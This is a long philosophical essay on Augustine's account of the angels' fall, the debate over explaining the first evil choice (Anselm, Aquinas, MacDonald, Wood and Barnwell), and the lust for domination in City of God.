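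The angel's gifts did provide something to love. *On Free Choice* III.25, in the translation Wiebe uses, describes a mind that "gets in its own way" when it tries to imitate God by enjoying its own power. An angel that looked away from God and at itself saw something splendid. If two chess prodigies are equally talented, one may be absorbed in the game and the other in how good he is at it. Talent did not make the second boy vain, since the first has just as much, but it gave him more to be vain about than a mediocre player has.

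The fallen angels' intelligence did not protect them. Augustine says in XI.16 that angels rank above human beings by nature, but that by the standard of justice a good human being ranks above a bad angel. We therefore can't judge from a creature's abilities whether it loves the right things.

However, only a gifted creature can fall in this way. Augustine reasons that the fallen angels' misery is evidence of how good their nature is, just as blindness is evidence that the eye was made to see.

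### Two people and one temptation

To show what it means for a will to make the difference, Augustine imagines two men who are alike in mind and body (XII.6). Both see the same beautiful person, but one wants to enjoy that beauty illicitly while the other restrains his desire. Augustine asks what made one man's will bad and left the other's good.

Augustine considers what could explain why only one of the two men gave in. Both saw the same beauty, and they had the same kind of flesh and the same temperament. An evil spirit may have whispered to the one who gave in, but he still had to consent, and in any case Augustine stipulates that both felt the same temptation with the same force. The only difference he can find is that only one was willing to give in.

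Wiebe reports William Babcock's objection that Augustine gets his result by removing everything but the will in advance. Wiebe answers that Augustine used the example to illustrate a conclusion he had already reached, not to prove it. This seems right, and it limits what the example can show. Nobody has met two men who differ only in their wills. Even identical twins brought up together have different friends and sleep badly on different nights, and if one of them cheated on his wife, most of us would look for a difference we had missed. The example cannot show that we would be wrong to look, but it does make clear that Augustine thinks a man can be blamed only if nothing outside his will settled what he would do.

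The two men also stand in for two angels, who had the same nature and the same God before them.

Augustine then raises a problem for his own account. If the man corrupted his own will, then before that he was a good creature, made by a good God. Augustine has ruled out every outside cause, so it now looks as if something good produced something evil.

### The deficient cause

An efficient cause is whatever brings a thing about, as a carpenter brings about a table. Augustine says in XII.7 that nobody should look for the efficient cause of an evil will, because it has only a deficient one. In his view, a will becomes evil by falling away from what has the most being towards something that has less, and a falling away isn't something that anybody makes. He is applying his view of evil as a lack to the will itself.

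In the next chapter, Augustine argues that creatures' acts have efficient causes in so far as they do something positive, and deficient causes in so far as they fall short. For example, a burglar opening a safe uses patience, steady fingers and a knowledge of locks, all of which have causes and are good in themselves. The evil lies in his failure to give the owner's claim its proper weight. Augustine would say that this failure is something missing from the act, so there is no extra ingredient whose maker we could find.

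Augustine compares looking for such a cause to trying to see darkness or hear silence. A woman who wakes in a shuttered room knows that it is dark because her eyes see nothing, and that the house is silent because her ears hear nothing. Similarly, the mind understands things by grasping their form, and where form is missing, it can register only the absence. Augustine asks his readers not to expect an answer that he knows he does not have.

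This was Augustine's settled view. He repeats it in XII.9, and a writer in Commonweal counts at least three other places where he sets it out.

Wiebe quotes the philosopher Peter King's warning that Augustine's "deficient cause" is not a second kind of cause alongside the efficient kind. King takes the deficiency to be a feature of the evil will itself, its failure to do something. His reading is safer, because a deficiency that came before the evil will and produced it would be the sort of earlier cause that Augustine has spent a chapter ruling out. It leaves open whether an act without such a cause can make sense, a question that troubled Anselm of Canterbury in the eleventh century and has also troubled modern critics.

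### What creation from nothing adds

Augustine still has to explain how a good creature can fall short. In XII.6 he asks whether the man's will became evil because it was a nature or because it was made of nothing, and he chooses the second. He means that God used no material to make his creatures and did not make them out of himself.

According to Book XI.10, God is whatever he has. His wisdom is not separate from him, so he cannot lose it. A creature has wisdom as air has light. The air never turns into light, and it goes dark when the light leaves. An angel's wisdom and happiness also come from outside it, and it can turn away from their source.

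All of this makes the fall possible but not necessary. God made the good angels out of nothing too, and they did not fall, so being made out of nothing does not explain why any angel did. In XII.8 Augustine says that God's nature can never fail, while natures made out of nothing can. He adds that a will becomes evil only if it is willing to, so its failings are voluntary and God may justly punish them.

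Augustine's answer in XII.6 fits the rest of Book XII only as an account of how something good could come to have an evil will, though it is easy to misread as naming a cause. If being made of nothing produced the evil will, every creature would have one, and the fault would go back to the God who made them that way.

### Was the devil ever happy?

The fall is puzzling because the angel seems to have had everything. Augustine found it hard to say how happy the angel had been. According to XI.13, full happiness requires enjoying God without interruption and knowing for certain that this enjoyment will last. The angels who fell cannot have known this, since their enjoyment was going to end.

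In *City of God* XI.11, Augustine argues that the angels who fell could not have been fully happy beforehand. If they knew that they would fall, they were afraid; if they expected to stay, they were mistaken; and if they were unsure, the doubt itself kept them from full happiness. Similarly, on the day before her firm closes, a woman who loves her job either knows about the closure and dreads it or is content only because she is mistaken.

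The angels who fell were not miserable beforehand. Augustine compares them with Adam, who was happy in Eden without knowing whether his happiness would last. Adam had more present comfort than any good person today, but someone certain of heaven would be happier than Adam, even under torture.

Augustine is sure that the good angels now know they will never fall, but in XI.13 he leaves open when they learned this. God may have told them at the start without telling the others, but then the two groups were never equals, which Augustine finds hard to believe. If they began as equals, the good angels learned only after the others had fallen that they were safe. He also considers a third possibility, that the devil refused God from the first moment of his existence and so never shared the other angels' happiness.

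*The Literal Meaning of Genesis* favoured something close to the third possibility. There the devil refuses a happiness that God offers him, and so loses it without ever having had it. In XI.15 Augustine moves away from this view, because Ezekiel's words about perfection suggest a time before the sin. Wiebe says that from about 420 Augustine was certain of the second possibility, that all the angels began in the same upright state and the good ones later received their assurance as a reward. In a late work on grace, Augustine writes that the devil had enjoyed a lesser happiness that was still without defect.

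Wiebe admits that he is correcting Augustine when he rejects any interval between the angels' creation and the fall. He argues that the good angels were fully happy from the moment God made them. To be fully happy they had to know that they were safe, and on Augustine's own account they could know this only once the others had fallen, so the fall must have happened at the instant of creation. Wiebe also argues that only a creature with a body can live one way for a time while its underlying desire is for something else. His version is tidier, but it makes Ezekiel's perfect creature one who was offered perfection and never lived in it, which few readers would get from the verse.

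The angel's lack of assurance is also a problem for the argument by elimination. An angel who did not know whether he would stay happy did lack something, and he may have reached for power to make himself safe. Augustine's later view gives him a reply. If all the angels began without assurance and many stayed faithful, the lack of it cannot explain why only some fell. This reply fails if God told some angels they would stay happy and not others. Augustine's remark in XII.9 that the good angels may have received more help from God raises the same problem, because that help would also be a difference between the two groups that their own wills did not make.

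## Can the first wrong choice be made intelligible?

If God gave all the angels the same help, nothing seems to explain why only some of them fell. Augustine's critics have long raised this objection, and his defenders have looked for an answer that doesn't blame God.

### Cause or chance

Augustine needs the angel to be guilty of his evil will, but neither of the two accounts of its origin makes him guilty. If something in the angel's nature caused it, God is to blame, because God made that nature. If nothing caused it, it looks like something that happened to the angel, as a muscle spasm happens to a sleeper, and nobody is to blame.

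In *Augustine on Sin and Moral Agency* (1988), William Babcock argues that Augustine never managed to explain how wholly good agents came to will evil. Augustine had told the Manichaeans that a sin counts as someone's own act only if that person wills it freely. In the 390s he became convinced that only the first human beings had sinned in this way, and he then had to explain how the first evil will arose. Babcock thinks that on Augustine's account it arose either because God withheld grace or at random. If it arose at random, Babcock writes, it was "an event of pure happenstance rather than the agent's own act" (quoted in Timpe's *The Arbitrariness of the Primal Sin*, 2018).

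The Anselm scholar Katherin Rogers thinks Augustine's view traces the first wrong choice back to God. She reads him as holding that a will always follows what it most desires. God gave the angel his desires, his knowledge and his surroundings, so on this reading God settled what the angel would do. Timpe calls her reading controversial. It also fits badly with Augustine's example in *City of God* XII.6 of two men who feel the same temptation and respond differently.

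In *On Free Choice*, Augustine asks how the first man was seduced if God made him wise, and why God is not the cause of vice if God made him foolish. He answers that there is a middle state between wisdom and folly. According to Willows's *Augustine, the Origin of Evil and the Mystery of Free Will* (2014), the philosopher T. D. J. Chappell posed a sharper version of the dilemma in 1994, asking whether God made Adam morally perfect or imperfect. A morally perfect being cannot fall, and if Adam was imperfect, his fall was God's fault.

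Willows replies that the argument depends on what "imperfect" means. If it means "bound to fall", Chappell has left out creatures who can fall but need not. If it means "able to fall", then Adam was imperfect, but it doesn't follow that God is to blame. An examiner who passes a competent driver isn't responsible if she later drives into a wall, even though he licensed someone who was able to crash. This seems right, but it deals only with the possibility of a fall and doesn't explain why a creature who could have stood fell instead.

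### The angel who did not pay attention

Scott MacDonald tries to make the first wrong choice intelligible in "Primal Sin", a 1998 essay that Timpe discusses in detail. According to MacDonald, the angel knew that God was the highest good. If he had kept this in mind, he would have seen that reason required him to love God above everything else. Instead he attended to a lesser good, which was still worth wanting, and chose it. MacDonald calls this "a kind of carelessness in practical reasoning". He thinks nobody could knowingly prefer a lesser good while attending fully to a greater one.

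One of MacDonald's examples is a man who goes for coffee with a colleague although he had agreed to take his children to the park. The man still knows about the promise, but he doesn't consider it when he decides. His choice isn't random, because he has an ordinary motive in wanting the coffee. His failure to think of the promise has no motive, but MacDonald says it doesn't need one, because it isn't something the man does.

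Timpe tests this with a man called Gene, who eats pistachio ice cream every night. If Gene has never heard that sugar is linked to diabetes, his ignorance excuses him. If he knows and doesn't think about it, we may well blame him, perhaps because he has spent years training himself not to notice. The angel had no past in which to form such a habit. So either he was unable to attend to what he knew, in which case God made him that way, or he was able to and didn't, in which case the lapse is as unexplained as the choice it was supposed to explain. Rogers adds that if the lapse isn't an act, it is hard to see how the angel deserves blame for it.

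It is also harder to explain how an angel with a perfectly sound mind could overlook the goodness of God than how a person could forget a trip to the park. Wood (2016), in *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil*, compares MacDonald's angel to a regular visitor to the Louvre who tries to steal the Mona Lisa because he sees it, wants it, and happens not to think about the guards.

The philosopher Brian Leftow suggested to Timpe that we should let angels have passions, since a very strong desire can drive out other thoughts. Timpe answers that this raises the same question again. If the angel couldn't resist the passion, he is innocent, and if he could, we still don't know why he didn't. The suggestion would also weaken Augustine's example, because he chose the angel partly to exclude such pressures.

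### Refusing to explain

Perhaps the search for an explanation is a mistake. Chappell calls Augustine's position the "No-Explanation Account". On this view, understanding something means knowing its cause, and the first evil will has only a deficient cause, so there is nothing to understand. The historian of ideas Robert Brown likewise called any attempt to explain the first evil will "a conceptual blunder", and observed that naming pride as the cause only renames the fall.

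There is a good argument for this refusal. If the angel's choice made complete sense given everything he knew, he would have been right to make it. A wrong choice can have reasons in its favour, as the coffee did, but they cannot fully justify it. We should therefore expect any account of the angel's reasons to be incomplete.

Chappell doesn't think that calling the fall inexplicable is enough alone, since that wouldn't make it possible for a morally perfect being to fall. Chappell therefore also relies on Augustine's idea that creatures made out of nothing can fall but don't have to.

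Willows defends the refusal but suggests that the mystery lies in free will itself, whether the choice is good or bad. He finds the idea of a deficient cause unclear. Augustine may mean that an absence caused the evil will, as a plant wilts because nobody watered it, but then someone may ask whether God should have supplied what was missing. Or he may mean that nothing caused the evil will, in which case it is hard to see how it belonged to the angel.

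He takes this idea from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who imagines a woman called Alice deciding whether to lie. She is about equally inclined either way, and she tells the truth. God then rewinds the world to the moment before her decision and lets it run again, a thousand times. She lies in roughly half the replays. Neither we nor even God could predict her next choice from anything about her beforehand, so the choice looks like chance, even if she causes it herself. Yet van Inwagen also rejects the view that our choices could be free if earlier events fixed them, since nobody has any say over the past or the laws of nature. He still believes in free will, and concludes that it is a mystery.

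If he is right, the angels who stayed faithful are as mysterious as those who fell, and anyone who believes in this kind of freedom has the same problem as a defender of Augustine. But Alice was evenly balanced between lying and telling the truth. An angel with every reason to love God doesn't seem to be balanced in that way, and we would like to know what drew him away.

### Anselm's two wills

Anselm addressed this question in *On the Fall of the Devil*, a dialogue between a teacher and his student written between 1080 and 1086. The student repeats an answer he has heard, that the devil did not persevere in goodness because God did not give him perseverance. This answer seems to make the fall God's doing. Rogers identifies it as Augustine's, although Anselm doesn't name him.

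Anselm replies that nobody can give a gift unless someone accepts it. In Wood's illustration, John offers Tom a horse but doesn't give him one, because Tom turns it down. In the same way, God offered perseverance to all the angels, and the devil lacked it because he did not take it. He wanted something else that he couldn't have along with it, though he didn't dislike perseverance itself.

To show how this preference could be the devil's own, Anselm says that God gave every angel two inclinations. One is a will for happiness, which seeks whatever will benefit the angel. The other is a will for justice, by which Anselm means keeping one's will right for its own sake. Rogers compares the will for justice to a desire that one's other desires be in proper order. Unlike the two powers of the Manichaeans, both of Anselm's wills are good and come from God.

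An angel with only one of these wills could not sin. Barnwell (2017), in *The ‘harder problem’ of the devil’s fall is still a problem*, explains that an angel with only a will for happiness would have to pursue happiness in everything it did, so nobody could blame it for taking too much, or praise it. By the same reasoning, an angel with only a will for justice would have nothing to draw it away from justice, so it would deserve no credit for behaving well. An angel with both wills can seek happiness within the limits of justice or ignore those limits. Barnwell points out that on Anselm's theory everyone always wants happiness, so the choice is whether to let justice restrain that wish.

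Anselm doesn't say what the devil wanted, calling it only "an extra something" that the angels did not receive at the start but could earn by staying loyal. It was a real good, and God later gave it to those who did. The devil therefore sinned by wanting something before he was supposed to, though he would have received it if he had stayed loyal, like a daughter who takes the ring her mother was keeping for the daughter's wedding.

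In Anselm's account, the devil knew that he would deserve punishment but not that God would actually punish him. Anselm thinks this ignorance was necessary because a happy creature could not have willed something it was certain would make it miserable. With that certainty, the devil would also have had reasons of both self-interest and justice to obey. He had reason to doubt that he would be punished, since God had never punished anyone and seemed unlikely to condemn a creature he had made good.

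When the student in Anselm's dialogue asks why the devil willed what he shouldn't have, the teacher answers, "Only because he willed". In philosophers' terms, Anselm has given no contrastive explanation, which is an account of why somebody did one thing rather than another. The will for happiness explains why the devil might take the forbidden good, and the will for justice explains why he might not, but neither explains why he took it rather than refusing it.

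Rogers accepts this and thinks that no contrastive explanation is possible. On her reading of Anselm, God wanted creatures who help to make their own characters and so faintly copy his independence. They couldn't do this if an earlier cause settled every choice. Her suggestion also makes pride easier to understand. If creatures really are the source of their choices, then a proud creature exaggerates a truth about itself when it acts as if it were the source of everything it has.

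### Aquinas on wanting a good thing wrongly

In question 63 of the first part of his *Summa Theologiae*, *The Malice Of The Angels With Regard To Sin*, Aquinas asks how an angel can sin at all. Angels before the fall made no mistakes about what was good, so it seems they could want only what was good, and wanting that is not a sin.

Aquinas answers that there are two ways to sin. Someone may choose a thing that is bad in itself, such as adultery. This always involves an error, because passion or habit makes the bad thing look good at the time. An unfallen angel has no passions or bad habits, so it could not have sinned this way. But someone may also choose a good thing while disregarding the rule that should govern the choice. Aquinas's example is a person who prays without heeding the church's order for prayer. This kind of sin doesn't require ignorance, only a failure to consider what one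 ought to consider. The angel sinned in this second way, by seeking his own good without regard to God's will.

Every creature can go wrong like this because only God's will is its own standard. Aquinas gives the example of a carpenter, who can cut crookedly because the standard of a straight cut is something other than his hand. If his hand were the standard, every cut he made would be straight.

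Aquinas believes that the devil wanted to reach complete happiness by his own power instead of receiving it from God. He says that this more or less agrees with Anselm, and he adds that a wish to rule over others followed from it. He doesn't believe that the devil wanted to be God's equal. The devil was too intelligent to think that possible, and he wouldn't have wanted it anyway, because a creature that turned into another kind of thing would cease to exist, which is why a donkey doesn't want to be a horse.

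He also uses the dilemma about causes to settle when the fall happened. Whatever a thing does in the first instant of its existence comes from its maker, just as a leg lame from birth limps as soon as it moves. So if the devil had sinned in his first instant, the fault would have been God's. This counts against Wiebe's proposal that the angels fell at the moment they were created.

The failure to consider that Aquinas describes is close to the failure to attend that MacDonald describes, and it raises the same question of why one angel failed and another did not. But Aquinas uses it to answer a different question, how a creature can do wrong without wanting anything bad or being mistaken about what is good. His answer shows that the angel's sin involves no contradiction, but it doesn't explain why the angel sinned.

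### Wood's harder problem

Wood thinks most writers have stopped too early, at what he calls the hard problem of how the devil's choice could be both free and morally significant. He believes Anselm solved it, because on Anselm's account the choice had no determining cause yet expressed desires the devil really had. The harder problem is how the choice could be rational from the devil's own point of view.

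To show the difference, Wood imagines a man who can have either a fortune or a piece of cake and takes the cake. We would not be satisfied to hear that he was free to take it, or that he wanted it more. Those answers might be enough if he had been choosing between cake and ice cream. Choosing between God and anything else is more like choosing between the fortune and the cake.

God gave the angels their desires, which makes the problem worse. If he made them prefer the forbidden good, he is responsible for the fall. If he made them prefer perseverance, the devil acted against his own preferences. And if he made them want both equally, he put them at risk of falling and then punished those who fell.

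Wood's solution comes from economics. Economists who study consumers ask how much of each good a person wants, given that money spent on one can't be spent on another. They draw an indifference curve through combinations the person likes equally well, and assume that everyone prefers a higher curve to a lower one. A budget line shows which combinations the person can afford, and the best choice is the point where that line just touches the highest curve it meets. Wood suggests that angels have a limited amount of attention in place of money, so the more they give to one good, the less they have for another.

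A small example shows how this works. The numbers are only an illustration and are not Wood's. Suppose that each angel has 12 units of attention to divide between perseverance (P) and the forbidden good (F), and that

happiness = P × P × F.

Counting P twice means the angels have a stronger taste for perseverance, as Wood thinks a good God would have arranged. The best division is 8 units for P and 4 for F, which gives a happiness of 256. Moving one unit in either direction lowers happiness, to 243 with 9 for P and 3 for F, or to 245 with 7 and 5.

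God now limits the angels to 2 units of F, which is less than they would like. In Wood's model he instead asks them to act as if F cost more than it does, but the effect here is the same. An obedient angel moves to 10 and 2, and his happiness drops to 200. The devil stays at 8 and 4, which keeps his happiness at 256. That choice is still within his budget, and he doesn't expect punishment. By his own standards he has chosen sensibly, based on tastes that are good and come from God.

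At this point the devil still prefers perseverance, so he isn't yet the devil of Christian tradition. Wood therefore adds two later stages, in which the devil gloats over his success and his taste for the forbidden good grows. If his happiness becomes P × F × F, he will move to 4 of P and 8 of F. In the end he cares only about F and gives it all his attention. Economists draw the preferences of addicts in a similar way, though Wood doesn't want to call the devil an addict.

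| | Perseverance | Forbidden good | Happiness by the original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient angels | 10 | 2 | 200 |
| The devil when he first disobeys | 8 | 4 | 256 |
| The devil after his tastes shift | 4 | 8 | 128 |
| The devil at the end | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The last column shows how a choice that makes sense at first can end in ruin. The devil ends up with nothing he would have valued at the start, but by then his tastes have changed.

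### Barnwell's reply

Barnwell makes four objections to this model, some stronger than others. One is that the model undermines itself. In Anselm's story, an angel either takes the forbidden good or perseveres, and cannot do some of each. Wood proposes that an angel counts as choosing the forbidden good once he consumes more of it than of perseverance. In the example above, that would require at least 7 units. But the devil falls with only 4, before he counts as having chosen the forbidden good, even though that choice is supposed to cause his fall.

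An anonymous referee replied that the devil sins as soon as he disobeys, whatever the proportions. This seems right, since a husband who gives most of his love to his wife and some to a mistress has still wronged his wife. Barnwell answers that a husband can divide his love, whereas an angel's choice is all or nothing. That is a fair point about Anselm. But Wood also says that angels can divide their attention. If they can, his model doesn't need the tipping point, and it can depart from Anselm without contradicting itself.

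Barnwell also argues that the model makes God a tyrant who punishes the devil forever for a trifle. The later stages don't answer this objection, because if they followed inevitably from the first disobedience, the trifle led to everything else, and if they didn't, an angel who stopped there would still have fallen. God also started the devil at 8 and 4, so the devil fell by staying where God had put him.

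The complaint about staying put is weak, since a tenant who refuses to leave when his lease ends also does wrong by staying where his landlord put him. The complaint about the punishment is stronger, because Wood himself wanted to clear God of cruelty. But a choice may make sense to the person who makes it whether or not the punishment is fair. Barnwell also acknowledges that Anselm thought even the slightest sin deserved eternal separation from God.

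His objection about the good angels is much more damaging. They settled for 200 when they could have had 256, which no rational person would do according to consumer theory. Wood's account therefore makes sense of the devil's choice but makes the good angels' choice irrational.

Wood suggests that the good angels may have expected punishment for disobedience or hoped for a reward for obedience. Barnwell's final objection is that this brings back the hard problem. The devil had the same intelligence and evidence, so why did he calculate differently? If God gave him different powers of reasoning, God is responsible. If not, the devil was unlucky. Barnwell considers whether two equally reasonable minds might disagree about the same evidence, but whatever led each to his conclusion would still have to be either the way God made him or luck.

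These last two objections hold, and they don't depend on the details of Wood's curves. If all the angels have the same tastes, beliefs and options, and one option is best, then any angel who chooses another is choosing what is worse by his own standards. Giving obedience a value of its own doesn't help. Suppose that obeying God is worth an extra 100 points. The good angels now have 300 and are perfectly rational, but the devil blunders by settling for 256. If obedience is worth exactly 56 points, the two options tie and either choice is rational, but nothing explains why an angel chooses one over the other.

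Anselm would probably say that the good angels gave up some happiness because it was just to do so, and weren't trying to maximise anything. Wood says much the same when he describes them as choosing to be less happy in order to serve God. This is a sensible reason to obey. But a choice can then make sense by either of two standards, happiness or justice, and no further standard explains which one an angel will follow, so we are left with Anselm's answer, "Only because he willed".

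Barnwell concludes that we must either give God some responsibility for the fall, accept a mystery, or deny that the fall happened. He also doubts that Wood's two problems are distinct, since both concern what moved the devil when all his motives are taken together. Wood's distinction still seems useful, because his model explains how a forbidden good could attract a sound mind that wants nothing bad, though not why the devil gave in to that attraction.

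### Describing a fall without predicting one

Augustine, Anselm and Aquinas largely agree that in the first sin, a creature that lacked nothing it needed pursued a real good on its own terms, disregarding a rule it knew. This describes overreach specifically enough to exclude other kinds of wrongdoing. It doesn't fit a starving man who steals bread, or a nurse who gives the wrong dose because the bottle was mislabelled.

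We can't use a description like this to predict when the act will occur. A university can define plagiarism precisely and recognise it in an essay, but it can't use the definition to predict which student will copy. For that it needs other evidence, such as a looming deadline or a history of cheating. Timpe notes that every sin after the first has earlier sins among its causes. Anyone who knows Gene's habits can guess what he will eat tonight. The first angel had no habits or history, so even an observer who knew everything about him could not have guessed what he would do.

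## The lust for domination: how pride becomes rule over others

The first angel wanted a lordship of his own but had no realm to rule, whereas a proud human being can find others to command in households, cities and empires. Augustine took his phrase for the lust for domination, *libido dominandi*, from Sallust, a Roman politician and historian of the first century BC whose books were standard reading in Roman schools.

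### From Sallust to Augustine

Near the start of his book on Catiline's conspiracy, Sallust says that people once lived without greed, each content with what he had. Then Cyrus in Asia and the Spartans and Athenians in Greece began to subdue cities and nations, and to treat the lust for domination as a sufficient reason for war. Augustine quotes this passage in *City of God* III.14 and adds that this lust troubles and crushes the human race. He thus turns a motive that Sallust thought certain peoples acquired at a certain time into a vice that anyone may be prone to.

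Augustine also finds the lust for domination in Rome much earlier than Sallust did. Sallust admired the early Romans and, as *A Burning Passion for Domination* recounts, blamed greed for money and lust for power for the decay of the late Republic. Augustine takes his example from the age of the kings. Rome's third king, Tullus Hostilius, attacked Alba, the town from which the Romans traced their descent, because a long peace had become tedious. After heavy losses, the two armies agreed to settle the war by a fight between three brothers from each side. One Roman survived. His sister was engaged to one of the dead Albans, and when she wept at the sight of the spoils, her brother killed her. Augustine thinks she was more humane than the whole Roman people, who were celebrating.

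Augustine asks his readers to set aside the words "glory" and "victory" and look at what Rome did. He can find no offence by Alba that would justify Rome's war against it. He sees nothing to admire in a war between a mother city and its daughter, since nobody could bear to watch a father and son fight as gladiators. He also plays on the Latin word for "conquer", writing that the lust for domination had conquered Rome while Rome celebrated conquering Alba.

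### The master who has a master

Augustine had already made this point in the preface to Book I, where he writes that the earthly city may be mistress of the nations but "is itself ruled by its lust of rule" (translation hosted by the Bibliothek der Kirchenväter, an online library of early Christian texts). He also quotes Virgil's *Aeneid*, where Rome's mission is to spare the humbled and crush the proud. He sets this beside the biblical saying that God resists the proud and gives grace to the humble, because he thinks the Romans were claiming God's work as their own.

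A desire for obedience can rule the person who has it. If a headmaster wants authority so that he can keep order, he can go home once the school is quiet. But if he wants obedience for itself, he has to keep finding occasions for it, and a single pupil who shrugs at him can spoil his day, because he depends on the people he commands. In *City of God* IV.3 Augustine writes that a good man is free even if he is a slave, while a wicked king is a slave to as many masters as he has vices.

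The claim that the ruler is himself a slave is easy to overstate. The Albans lost their city, and Tullus suffered nothing comparable when he gave in to his ambition. A tyrant who enjoys his life won't see himself as a slave, and Augustine can call him one only because he thinks a will is free when it loves things in the right order. Readers who don't share that view can still accept the weaker claim that people with this craving find it hard to give up power, even when keeping it means losing most of what they value.

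### How pride turns into domination

Augustine explains the step from pride to domination in XIX.12, a chapter about peace. He argues that everyone wants peace, including people who start wars, because they are fighting for a peace that suits them better. Robbers keep peace among themselves so that they can rob others more safely. Even a robber too strong and suspicious to work with anyone wants peace at home, where he expects his wife and children to obey his every look and punishes them if they don't. He sees that his household is peaceful when everyone in it is subject to one head, himself. If a whole city offered to serve him as his family does, he would come out of hiding and live openly as a king, as greedy and wicked as before.

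Augustine says people want this sort of peace because they are proud, and a proud person imitates God perversely. Pride "abhors equality with other men under Him", and a proud person tries to put his own rule over his equals in place of God's.

Augustine's argument is compressed, but we can fill in the steps from his account of pride. A proud person wants God's position, and God has no equals, so the proud person can't be content as one of many creatures with the same standing and the same master. But other people have wills of their own. He can't change their nature, which is the same as his, but he can make them obey, so that they seem to exist for his sake.

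The robber copies God's supremacy but leaves out the rest of what God does. Augustine believes that God made the people he rules, needs nothing from them and rules them for their good. The robber needs his family's obedience to feel like their master, and he gives them what Augustine calls an unjust peace.

A proud person need not try to dominate others. A hermit who thinks everyone else a fool may want only to be left alone. Augustine discusses a similar case in Cacus, a monster in Virgil who lives alone in a cave and kills for food. Cacus has nobody to command, and wants only to eat and be left undisturbed. Augustine doubts that such a creature ever existed, since even tigers and kites live at peace with their mates and young, and human nature draws people together far more strongly. If so, most proud people will have others around them whom they might try to rule. But some people need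 company much less than others do, so pride tends towards domination without always leading to it.

### Why the desire has no natural stopping point

The lust for domination can continue after someone gains a throne, as it did with Tullus, who was already king when he attacked Alba. *The Politics of the Fall in St. Augustine of Hippo* (Giles, 2020) includes the passage from I.31 in which Augustine asks when the lust for power in arrogant hearts can rest until it has passed from one office to the next and reached sovereignty. The question seems to imply that sovereignty would be enough, but in XIX.12 he writes that wicked men would like all people and all things to serve a single head.

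Conquest doesn't satisfy the lust for domination, partly because domination involves a comparison. A would-be master still has an equal as long as anyone remains outside his control, and each conquest gives him new neighbours who don't obey him. Augustine's account of pride offers a deeper reason. A man who ruled the whole world would still not have created himself. He would need food, sleep and loyal guards, and he would die. Conquest brings him no closer to being his own source, so he has no reason to feel satisfied, though he may go on conquering.

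Augustine doesn't attribute this desire to every ruler. In IV.6 he quotes the historian Justinus, who says that the earliest kings usually guarded their borders rather than extending them. In I.31 Augustine says that such ambition needs a people corrupted by greed and sensuality, and that prosperity had corrupted the Romans. He praises the senator Scipio Nasica, who opposed the destruction of Carthage because he thought fear of a strong enemy kept his fellow citizens disciplined.

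Giles concludes that the lust for domination depends heavily on circumstances and marks a decline from an earlier love of glory. This fits I.31 but not III.14, where the same lust causes a war centuries before Rome was rich. In I.30 Augustine says that the Roman people as a whole had this lust before it triumphed in a few powerful men, who then enslaved the rest. Prosperity and the loss of a dangerous enemy seem to have released a desire that was already there.

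Many bullies never want to rule more than their own family or office. Augustine would reply that a robber stays a robber only because no city has offered to serve him. His claim is hard to check because hardly anyone receives such an offer. People may also keep seeking power for other reasons. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought they do so because nobody can keep what he has without acquiring more.

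### Why the love of glory is less dangerous

Augustine regards the love of human glory as a fault, though a useful one. In V.12 he defines glory as the judgment of people who think well of someone, so anyone who wants it must care about what other people admire. He remarks in V.19 that many people can recognise good moral qualities they lack. A politician who wants their respect therefore has a reason to be brave and not to steal public money, or at least to seem brave and honest.

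In V.15, Augustine explains Rome's success as God's reward to the early Romans, who resisted greed and worked for the public treasury instead of their own, hoping to win honour. Since they received an empire, he thinks they have nothing to complain about. The reward didn't make their motive good. As Giles points out, Augustine says in V.13 only that the love of praise made them less depraved, not that it made them saints.

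Someone who wants mastery and doesn't care what anybody thinks lacks this restraint. Augustine says that such a person very often pursues what he wants through the most open crimes. A man who loves glory may also cheat, but only in ways he can hide, so he might take a bribe but couldn't have a rival shot in the street.

Augustine's example is Nero, emperor from AD 54 to 68, who he says reached the summit of this vice and was notorious for both cruelty and self-indulgence. Augustine thinks lovers of glory restrain themselves because they fear displeasing people who are free to judge them. Nero showed little of this fear, even though ancient historians describe him as desperate for applause. He sang in public and competed for prizes in Greece, but Suetonius, one of those historians, reports that he also organised thousands of men to clap for him and let nobody leave the theatre while he sang.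 Applauding him on command was a way of obeying him.

The restraint isn't reliable. Augustine warns that people who take too much pleasure in glory are also prone to want domination. In V.12 he describes this happening to the Romans, who fought for their liberty, became famous for it, and then wanted to rule others. Giles thinks for Augustine the love of glory belongs to great souls and the lust for domination to small ones. Augustine's respect for some Roman heroes gives this reading some support, but the contrast is too sharp if one desire leads so easily to the other. Much also depends on what the public admires. The Romans called the conquest of Alba glorious, and in a society like that, an ambitious man will go to war to win respect.

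Indifference to praise does not prove good character, since both Nero and a saint may have it. According to Augustine, the saint differs because he cares little about people's praise but a good deal about their love. He wants even his enemies to become his fellow citizens in heaven.

### Romulus, Cain and the pirate

In XV.5 Augustine compares Romulus with Cain, who also killed his brother. According to legend, Romulus killed Remus when they were founding Rome. Both wanted the glory of ruling the new city, and each would have had less of it while the other lived. Augustine comments that Romulus's power would have been smaller but better without the crime.

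Romulus's murder of Remus shows that domination is a private good, though government in general is not. The Roman Republic had two consuls at a time, and they could defend the city or repair its roads together without either losing by it. But Romulus wanted to be the only person whose will counted, and he could not share that with his brother.

Cain, whom Genesis describes as the founder of the first city, killed Abel out of envy rather than rivalry for power. Abel had no wish to rule in Cain's city and so did not threaten Cain's power. Cain envied him for being good when he himself was not, although goodness is a common good that Cain could have shared without leaving Abel any less. Augustine uses Romulus and Remus to show how members of the earthly city fight one another, and Cain to show how they hate members of the heavenly city. Cain's case also shows that the lust for domination does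 not explain all violence, which may break out where nobody is competing for power.

In a story Augustine takes from Cicero, Alexander the Great asks a captured pirate what he means by seizing the sea. The pirate replies that he means the same as Alexander does by seizing the whole earth, but people call him a robber because he has a small ship and call Alexander an emperor because he has a great fleet. Augustine calls this answer apt and true (IV.4). He points out that a gang of robbers also has a leader, an agreement among its members and rules for dividing the loot. If the gang grows until it holds cities and subdues peoples, it becomes a kingdom, "not by the removal of covetousness, but by the addition of impunity".

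Augustine says that kingdoms without justice are gangs, which leaves open whether any earthly kingdom has enough justice to escape the description.

### Ruling as a duty of care

Augustine describes a better kind of rule in XIX.14. He says that anyone who loves his neighbour as himself should harm nobody and help everyone he can, beginning with his own household. There, people give orders to those they look after. But in a just man's house, "even those who rule serve those whom they seem to command". They rule out of duty and mercy, not out of love of power or pride in their authority.

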